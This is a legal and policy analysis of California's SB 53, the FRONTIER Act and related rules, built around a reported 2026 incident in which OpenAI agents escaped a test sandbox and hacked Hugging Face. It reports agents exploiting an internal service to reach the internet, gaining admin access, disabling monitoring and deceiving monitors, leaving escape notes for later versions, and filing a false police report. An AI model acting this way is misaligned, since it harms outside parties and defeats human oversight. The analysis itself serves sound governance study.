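Other states have similar laws. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The coalition warned in a letter that the company may have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws, City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reports. The coalition made no formal finding, but its letter shows that officials outside California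 believe they can act without a frontier AI law of their own.

SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to statements in voluntary policies. If Anthropic falsely claimed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to have tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, it could face a penalty under the Act, even though no law requires that policy.

A company that sells shares, even privately, is also subject to federal securities law, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. Suppose a laboratory tells investors that outside experts approve every release, when they have approved none. If a regulator later stops a release for lack of testing, an investor could argue that the false claim concealed a serious business risk. In a typical fraud case, private investors must also prove that the company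 acted knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement and that it caused their loss. Many safety pledges would be too general to support such a claim.

These laws punish deception, and a company can break a promise without deceiving anyone. Suppose a company promises outside experts three weeks to test every model, but later gives them only one week. If the promise is in its compliance framework, the shorter test violates SB 53 even if no customer has read the framework. If the promise is in a voluntary policy and the company announces the shorter test before release, a deception claim would probably fail. If the company doesn't disclose the change and continues to advertise three weeks, it could be liable whether the promise is in a framework or a voluntary policy.

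The penalty for deception could exceed SB 53's maximum of $1 million. California seeks $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, but a misleading claim can reach many people. If a court counted each customer who received the claim as a separate violation, the total would reach $1 million with 400 customers and $600 million with 240,000.

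## Did California's law cover the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of its agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. California's SB 53 had been in force for just over six months by then, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in to the state. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its own framework. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on much older laws.

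### Was it a critical safety incident?

Under SB 53, a developer must report an event only if it meets one of four definitions of a critical safety incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the Act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state also considered the break-in below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Both accounts are probably right that the break-in did not have to be reported, but the Act's text leaves slightly more room for argument than they suggest.

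A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights if death or bodily injury results. The California Attorney General alleges in its complaint that swarms of OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Even if those systems held model weights, no account of these events mentions an injury.

The clause on catastrophic harm is a closer match. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, so the break-in was the kind of event it covers. But the break-in was far too small to qualify, and nobody has publicly claimed that it caused anything like $1 billion in damage.

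This clause covers "harm" from a catastrophic risk that materialises, without saying how much harm. A lawyer could make a strained argument that any harm counts, because OpenAI's testing created a foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack and part of that risk came true. But a risk of losing $1 billion has not really materialised if the loss is a small fraction of that.

Loss of control is the most natural description of the break-in, and OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the Act counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the same poor safeguards had let the agents attack a hospital instead of a software company, and a patient had been injured because doctors could not open her records, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 15 days.

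The remaining clause, which does not require any harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. That last condition exempts only tests designed to provoke this kind of deception, but KQED, in its summary of the law, seems to treat it as excluding the whole event because the agents escaped during an evaluation. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure how well the models could hack, which is not obviously the same as designing it to provoke deception of OpenAI. KQED itself wrote that nobody told the models "to leave the building".

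The deception is harder to show. According to KQED, the agents exploited an unknown flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services and moved from machine to machine until they found one with internet access. Doing so bypassed a control but didn't necessarily deceive anyone. The agents also used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, but the clause concerns deception of the developer.

Other incidents show some evidence of concealment. In its report on the lawsuit, the Associated Press quotes Bonta as alleging that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also noted that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were apparently in use, not under test, so the deception clause would be more likely to cover this case than the Hugging Face attack. It is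 not publicly known whether OpenAI reported it to the Office of Emergency Services, which will publish only anonymised totals.

If the July break-in qualified, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August at the latest, since OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Officials might not have learned much from a report by then. OpenAI had published its own account, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

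The gap in the law matters more for incidents that no company announces. In their November lawsuit against five AI companies, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups cite reports that several laboratories were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Neither seems to have injured anyone, so California's officials may have learned of them the same way the public did.

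### Did OpenAI break its framework?

The duty to follow a framework is separate from the duty to report incidents and does not depend on injury. The Attorney General could therefore seek a penalty if OpenAI broke one of its commitments, even if OpenAI had no duty to report the event.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, less than two months before the attack. The obvious sentence to test against the attack is "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." The agents' escape does not by itself show that this sentence was false.

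OpenAI has a good answer. Its sandbox did restrict outside connections, because the only route out was the internal service that fetched software packages. OpenAI did not write that its sandboxes were impossible to escape, and "by default" allows for exceptions. The sentence also appears under "Insider threats" in OpenAI's list of security measures, next to the screening and training of staff. The listed measures are meant to protect assets such as model weights and customer data. In that context, the sentence is about employees who might steal from OpenAI, and has little to do with protecting Hugging Face from OpenAI's models.

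The state could reply that OpenAI wrote "model execution" without limiting it to any purpose, and that a sandbox a model can leave does not do what the word implies. This argument would be much stronger if the escape was not a single surprise, because a default that fails for months is arguably no longer the default. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a breakout that had gone on for months.

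The framework's scope is also unclear. OpenAI applies its processes for assessing and mitigating risk to models it has released, and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework doesn't specify those cases, so OpenAI could argue that an internal evaluation was not one of them.

That argument has several weak points:

- The limit applies to OpenAI's processes for "systemic risk assessment and mitigation", which have their own chapter. The sandbox sentence is in a different chapter, on security.
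- One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had apparently been released already. The limit refers to models that OpenAI "has deployed externally", and does not clearly exclude later tests of the same model.
- An agent that escapes from its test environment has circumvented an oversight mechanism, which is the one internal risk that OpenAI did include.

Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the company could be accused of publishing an inadequate framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages risk from internal use, and the phrase "in some cases" gives little detail. OpenAI might respond that testing a model is not "using" it, and the Act does not define "use".

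Other passages in the framework could cause OpenAI more trouble than the sandbox sentence. The company wrote that its "environments are continuously monitored", that it uses internal monitoring for "early identification of potential risks", and that it triages, investigates and escalates potential safety incidents "as appropriate". Learning of an incident from an outsider does not breach these passages, because OpenAI lists outside notification among the ways it may detect one. Whether OpenAI breached them depends on what its own staff knew. If they saw warnings and did nothing, OpenAI probably failed to follow its procedure for incidents. If they never saw the warnings, OpenAI could say that it was monitoring, though badly, and the case would depend on how much monitoring "continuously" implies.

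The same facts are also relevant to SB 53's ban on misleading statements. If agents were already escaping in May and people at OpenAI knew, a framework that described its test environments as sandboxed and continuously monitored could have misled readers about how the company managed catastrophic risk. If nobody at OpenAI knew, the good-faith exception would depend on whether that ignorance was reasonable.

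On the public evidence, a claim based on monitoring and the handling of warnings looks stronger than one based on the sandbox sentence. But that claim would depend on internal records that only an investigation can obtain. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its framework.

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of a separate violation. The group says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Because that allegation concerns public releases, OpenAI could not rely on the framework's limited coverage of internal models, but resolving it would not settle anything about the break-in.

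### Letters and subpoenas

Officials outside California acted first. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They could not enforce California's law, so they relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

The letter contains three main requests. The first is that OpenAI preserve documents in eleven categories, such as earlier intrusions by its models, complaints about missing safeguards, and every policy or protocol for running evaluations safely. The second is that it protect employees who report unlawful conduct. The third is that it stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it can show that it can run them safely.

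Only a court could have compelled OpenAI to stop. The request to keep documents had more force, because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks sanctions if a lawsuit follows. The attorneys general also cited some awkward press reports. According to one, an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. According to another, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. An investigator would want to know whether a person or a model disconnected them, because if a model did, that might amount to deception of the developer.

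Alabama, one of the fifteen states, went further on its own. On 24 August, its Attorney General announced a subpoena over what the office called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California had opened its own investigation by early September. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report. He was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. That list, as summarised, does not include SB 53.

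California's attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI, as part of what Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described as a broader probe into cybersecurity risks from OpenAI's models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. Both could be correct, because the state's complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural.

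### What California pleaded in November

Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit (the OpenAI Foundation) and its business (OpenAI Group PBC) in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

The first page of the state's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint's introduction does not mention SB 53 or the Frontier Governance Framework by name. IBTimes UK, which gives the fullest press account of the claims, describes two, one under each of the older laws. SB 53 could still enter the case without a separate claim, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other statute as an "unlawful" business practice.

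The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models, but SB 53's enforcement section provides for a civil penalty and doesn't mention injunctions. Under the older laws, he also doesn't have to show that the break-in was a critical safety incident, or persuade a judge that a sentence about insider threats was a promise to contain agents.

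The state still relies on OpenAI's published commitments, but as evidence of deception. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed its usual safeguards during experiments, and continued despite evidence that the remaining protection was insufficient. The state adds that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under the fraud part of the Unfair Competition Law, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, whereas under SB 53 a breach of the framework would be enough by itself.

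The framework could therefore help either side. OpenAI disclosed there that its processes cover internal models only "in some cases", so the company can argue that it never promised full protection during tests. The state can answer that few customers read governance documents, and that OpenAI's general assurances about secure testing had no such qualification.

The public nuisance claim does not depend on promises. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to remove it. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. One difficulty is that Hugging Face is a single company, so the state also points to other incidents, including access to foreign government databases with sensitive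 health information, and argues that any internet-connected system could be next.

Foreseeability is central to both claims. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it harder for the company to claim surprise, especially where they described the danger clearly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, calling the attack "very weird and unprecedented", which gives OpenAI's side some support.

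### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri repeated that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. This may win the company some sympathy, but it is a weak legal defence because a danger the whole industry recognises is foreseeable.

Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This threshold for disclosure is far lower than SB 53's, but the framework is voluntary.

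The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes the claim about severity, citing a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

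Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and adopt other safeguards. He said it could also produce a fuller account of what happened through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Discovery may matter more for SB 53 because it could show what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, but a settlement before trial would probably keep much of that evidence private. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

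### The restructuring agreement

Bonta might also have been able to use the agreement he signed with OpenAI in 2025 over its restructuring, though the break-in did not obviously breach that agreement.

The agreement lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a release, but the agents escaped during a test, and one of the models was not yet public. The committee could have met every obligation before release without ever discussing the design of the test environment. SB 53 and OpenAI's framework have much the same weakness, because they also concentrate on the release of models to customers.

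The state's allegations better fit the clause that bars the board of OpenAI's business from weighing shareholders' interests in safety decisions. Bonta blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If discovery showed that directors had approved risky testing to launch products sooner, the state could argue that they broke this clause. A careless culture among staff would not be enough, because the clause governs the board's decisions. IBTimes UK's account of the lawsuit lists two claims, and neither is breach of the agreement.

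Critics doubt that the agreement has changed much. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review of its first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's eleven board members also sit on the board of the business. The critics see this as a conflict of interest, because those nine must serve both the nonprofit's mission and investors. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. OpenAI appointed Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent member. Since OpenAI did what the agreement required, the critics' complaint is about the terms that California and Delaware accepted.

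### Proposals to amend SB 53

On 3 August, Delangue called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had begun supporting only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the Act.

OpenAI wants the Act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI, according to The Next Web, limits to cases where a model could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. Developers would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

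The monitoring duty may be the most useful part, because a company has to notice an escape before it can report it. OpenAI has not said whether it will monitor models during training if the amendment fails.

The definition would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but others would remain. The table applies the definition to incidents that have come to light since June.

| Incident | Reportable under SB 53 now? | Within OpenAI's proposed definition? |
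|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent obtains non-public data from Australian government websites | Probably not | Yes, if the data were confidential |
| OpenAI's agents gain administrator access to its own critical systems | Only if they deceived OpenAI and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk | No, because no third party was involved |
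| OpenAI's internally deployed agents suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Possibly, on the same conditions | No, for the same reason |
| An Anthropic model sends a false report to the Philadelphia police | Probably not | Probably not, because it apparently bypassed no security controls |

OpenAI's definition covers harm to outsiders well but largely omits warning signs inside a laboratory. A model that disables its developer's monitoring may be more worrying than one that reads a confidential file, even if no other company is harmed. The request for stronger internal cybersecurity partly addresses this gap, but it would not by itself require a company to tell the state when its controls fail.

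Nathan Calvin of Encode, who has followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers still find it a novel idea that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps to have OpenAI say so. But he called the company's account of its past support for the Act "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider was more cynical, suggesting that OpenAI gets to advertise how formidable its unreleased models are and then take credit for restraining them. Even if he is right about the motive, the amendment would bind both OpenAI and its competitors.

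OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. Neither Newsom's office nor a spokesperson for Scott Wiener, the Act's author, responded to Politico's questions.

Wiener appears to have become less satisfied with the law over the summer. Soon after the attack, he told KQED that he still considered the law strong but the work unfinished. By 9 September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill also covered imminent threats to public safety, so it might have let the state respond to a break-in that injured nobody.

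On 18 November, two days after the lawsuit, California published broad recommendations for AI safety legislation. They include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, as Varona (2026) reported for Law360. The stated aim is to close a "gap" in federal oversight. Standards set by the state would be a larger change than OpenAI's amendment, because SB 53 lets developers choose their own. The recommendations will not bind any company unless the legislature enacts them.

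## Can one framework satisfy several governments?

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its European framework. This works because neither California nor the EU forbids what the other requires, so a company can write each part to the strictest rule that applies. The company must still send different reports to different offices, and a promise it makes for one government may become enforceable by another.

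OpenAI names only the Californian and European rules in the document. The last column of the table shows what New York will require from January 2027 and what Illinois will require for frameworks and audits from January 2028.

| Topic | OpenAI's text | California | EU | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | "Severe harm", including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Covered | Covered in general terms | Covered, since both use California's definition |
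| Harmful manipulation | An "exploratory" approach without tiers | Not required | Measurable tiers required | Not required |
| Six-monthly review of model reports | OpenAI decides every six months whether to update reports on its most capable models | Not required; a report is due when a new or substantially modified model comes out | Required, with exceptions | As in California |
| Responsible company | OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States, OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU | OpenAI OpCo LLC | OpenAI Ireland Limited | New York also wants a statement of owners and contact persons |
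| What the regulator receives | Reports "within the required deadlines" | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | The full framework, model reports and incident reports | Much the same as California; Illinois also receives a redacted audit report |

OpenAI combined the Californian and European rules mainly through a shared definition. In its framework, "systemic" risk means both catastrophic risk under SB 53 and systemic risk under the AI Act. The cross-reference is useful because OpenAI's own wording mentions more than 50 deaths but omits the serious injuries that California also counts. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would still be covered through the cross-reference.

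OpenAI dealt with the different reporting deadlines by promising to meet "the required deadlines" without specifying them, so the same wording covers both California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours. The procedures are in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the framework only outlines. That outline may not satisfy New York, which requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles incidents. The framework's one paragraph on outside experts may also lack enough detail, because it lists only things OpenAI "may" do.

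Including European promises in a Californian framework also creates a legal risk. Suppose OpenAI missed a six-monthly check on one of its most capable models. This would not be an offence under the European code, but it could be under SB 53, because the check is in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI could argue that it wrote the passage for models subject to the AI Act, and that SB 53 concerns only protocols for catastrophic risk. This would be a good argument for harmful manipulation, which is outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for a report on cyberattacks or biological weapons. A cautious company might prefer to write separate documents, or to label each passage with the law it serves, as OpenAI does in places.

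Naming a responsible company for each region gives regulators a contact, but it does not limit who can be liable. California's SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained the model. One bad safety decision could lead to a case against an American company in California and another against its Irish affiliate in Brussels.

### Recognition and pre-emption

A state can reduce duplication by recognising another government's rule, which means accepting compliance with that rule in place of its own. The state keeps its law and can withdraw the recognition. Pre-emption gives the state no such choice, because a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. California's SB 53 similarly overrides city and county rules adopted since 1 January 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risk, according to Plural Policy (2025).

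SB 53 allows California to recognise federal rules on incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are substantially similar to California's standards or more rigorous. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as a safe harbour for developers that comply with the federal rule. A developer that used it would still need a framework and transparency reports under California law. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that the office could designate. New York's office could perhaps use its general rulemaking power to accept reports in a federal format.

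Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to report an incident. California could decline to recognise the federal rule, because its own limit is 15 days. But if Congress pre-empted state reporting rules, California could no longer enforce its limit, even if it thought the federal one inadequate.

OpenAI had asked California for much broader recognition while the legislature was still considering SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant once they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that inconsistent rules would burden American companies and help Chinese competitors. He also wrote that states could not carry out tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise.

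Lehane was probably right about the tests, but signing a code or agreement is a poor substitute for a legal duty. A company can withdraw from the European code at any time, and the code requires it to publish only a summary of its framework. The federal agreements he cited, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provide for model evaluations but do not require the company to publish a framework and follow it. His proposal could therefore have left Californians without a published framework.

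The legislature did not adopt the proposal. OpenAI still welcomed the final Act as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. ZwillGen says the Act's yearly review of definitions must consider federal and international usage.

### Federal pressure without a federal law

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard",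 which CSIS reports would pre-empt existing and future state laws.

Neither document displaces SB 53. The president can direct federal officials by executive order but cannot repeal a state statute, and his recommendations to Congress have no legal force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the same argument from Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC opposes the administration's policy, but it is right about the law on this point.

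In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement with a more ambitious theory, under which a law such as Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its Act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The state may have had other reasons, but the episode suggests that a federal challenge can influence legislators even if no court rules on it.

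The administration has become more willing to examine the most powerful models itself. CSIS traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, its model with strong hacking skills. A June executive order created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to models before release. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. These measures give federal officials information and some control, but they do not create a public framework that a company could violate.

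### What the companies want from Congress

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) argues that Congress should pre-empt state law only if it enacts rules at least as rigorous as the strongest that Anthropic proposes, and only for the specific functions those rules take over, such as licensing evaluators. Under the proposal, courts would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and following the federal rules would not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law.

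These conditions are demanding because the duties Anthropic proposes go well beyond SB 53. Developers would publish risk reports every six months, certify each year that they had followed their frameworks, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Penalties would rise with global revenue. The duties would apply to models above the EU's computing threshold, which is lower than California's.

Anthropic's definition of a reportable incident, though, kept one of California's main limits, since loss of control would count only if it caused death or bodily injury. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under Anthropic's definition, OpenAI would probably not have had to report it.

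According to The Next Web, OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible laws while Congress debates, and their shared protections eventually become a national standard. OpenAI has backed the New York and Illinois laws, which are stricter than SB 53. Lehane now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the strategy "[s]eems kinda like normal federalism to me". The risk for OpenAI is that Congress could add requirements, as New York and Illinois both did when they copied California.

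The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues for pre-emption on economic grounds. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025. It is little evidence of the cost of three similar laws on frontier models.

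Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at a December panel that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses especially heavily. This concern is reasonable for rules that cover ordinary users of AI, but it applies much less to the frontier laws, which require frameworks only from large developers.

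### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, would turn much of California's SB 53 into federal law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their broader June draft, which included an audit requirement that IAPP's *A View from DC* traced to the Illinois law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, the same words that California uses.

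The bill would also fill several gaps in SB 53:

- A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so a company could no longer decide alone how vague to be.
- The framework duty would apply to developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million, which would bring in some laboratories with large investments and few sales.
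- Any loss of control of a frontier model would be a critical safety incident, whether or not it injured anyone.
- Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also need a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate, judged by whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

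Penalties for breaking the framework and reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). State attorneys general who opted in could enforce these rules. California's Attorney General might therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework duty but gain the power to enforce a federal one with a much larger potential penalty.

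The July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It may not cover all of them, because California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new". Developers would reply that the clause forbids states to "enforce" such obligations as well as to adopt them, and that the summary names SB 53.

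Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. The table shows what might happen to state rules under each version. The right-hand column is tentative because she had not released the full text by late November.

| State rule | Under the July bill | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a framework | Probably displaced | Survives if it protects the public more than the federal duty |
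| Duty to comply with the framework | Arguable, since the clause refers to *disclosing* frameworks | The same |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Probably displaced | The same |
| New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Probably displaced | Probably survives if the federal deadline is longer |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Probably survive, because they are outside the three areas | Probably survive |
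| Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Survive, because they apply to businesses generally | Survive |

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the laws in the last row, so even the July version would probably leave its claims intact.

A federal floor would lead to disputes over which state laws are more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports sooner than Congress does but count fewer events as incidents. A court would call the state law more protective if it compared only the deadlines, but it might not if it compared the two laws as a whole. Companies would also still have to follow stricter state rules, which is the patchwork that CCIA wants to end.

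Policymakers also disagree about how long pre-emption should last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have pre-empted state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, criticised that limit at the December panel as "a lifetime in AI". The pre-emption section of the July bill has no time limit, so states would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

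The bill had not progressed far by December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a September record, listed no action after the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on the same day. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and any bill this Congress has not passed will lapse in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

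A Democratic House may favour the floor, but the president can veto a bill, and his administration has asked for a national standard that displaces state laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will enter the House in January, proposes independently verified federal safety standards with fines for violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some rival bills go further, including one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

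Even if Congress displaced every state frontier law, OpenAI would still need to satisfy the EU. Its rules on harmful manipulation, for example, would have no federal counterpart, because the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover manipulation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

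The signatories largely decide what the accord means in practice. It lists the kinds of control a company should have, but each company designs its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, and the signatories are to develop standards together.

No law requires a company to sign the accord, and it is not legally enforceable, so a signatory can change its controls or abandon its commitments without legally breaching it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Officials cannot punish a breach itself, but the usual laws against deception would apply if a company falsely claimed to have an outside auditor.

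The accord falls between voluntary policy and binding law, but it is weak. The White House recognised commitments whose content the companies mostly write, and it gained no new power over the companies. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI is much stronger because a court can decide disputes about it. Under SB 53's recognition clause, the accord also could not replace California's incident reports, because none of the accord's four commitments is to report incidents to the government.

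Signatories have since agreed on some dates. The White House announced the following timetable after signatories met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for introducing internal controls |
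| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place; aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

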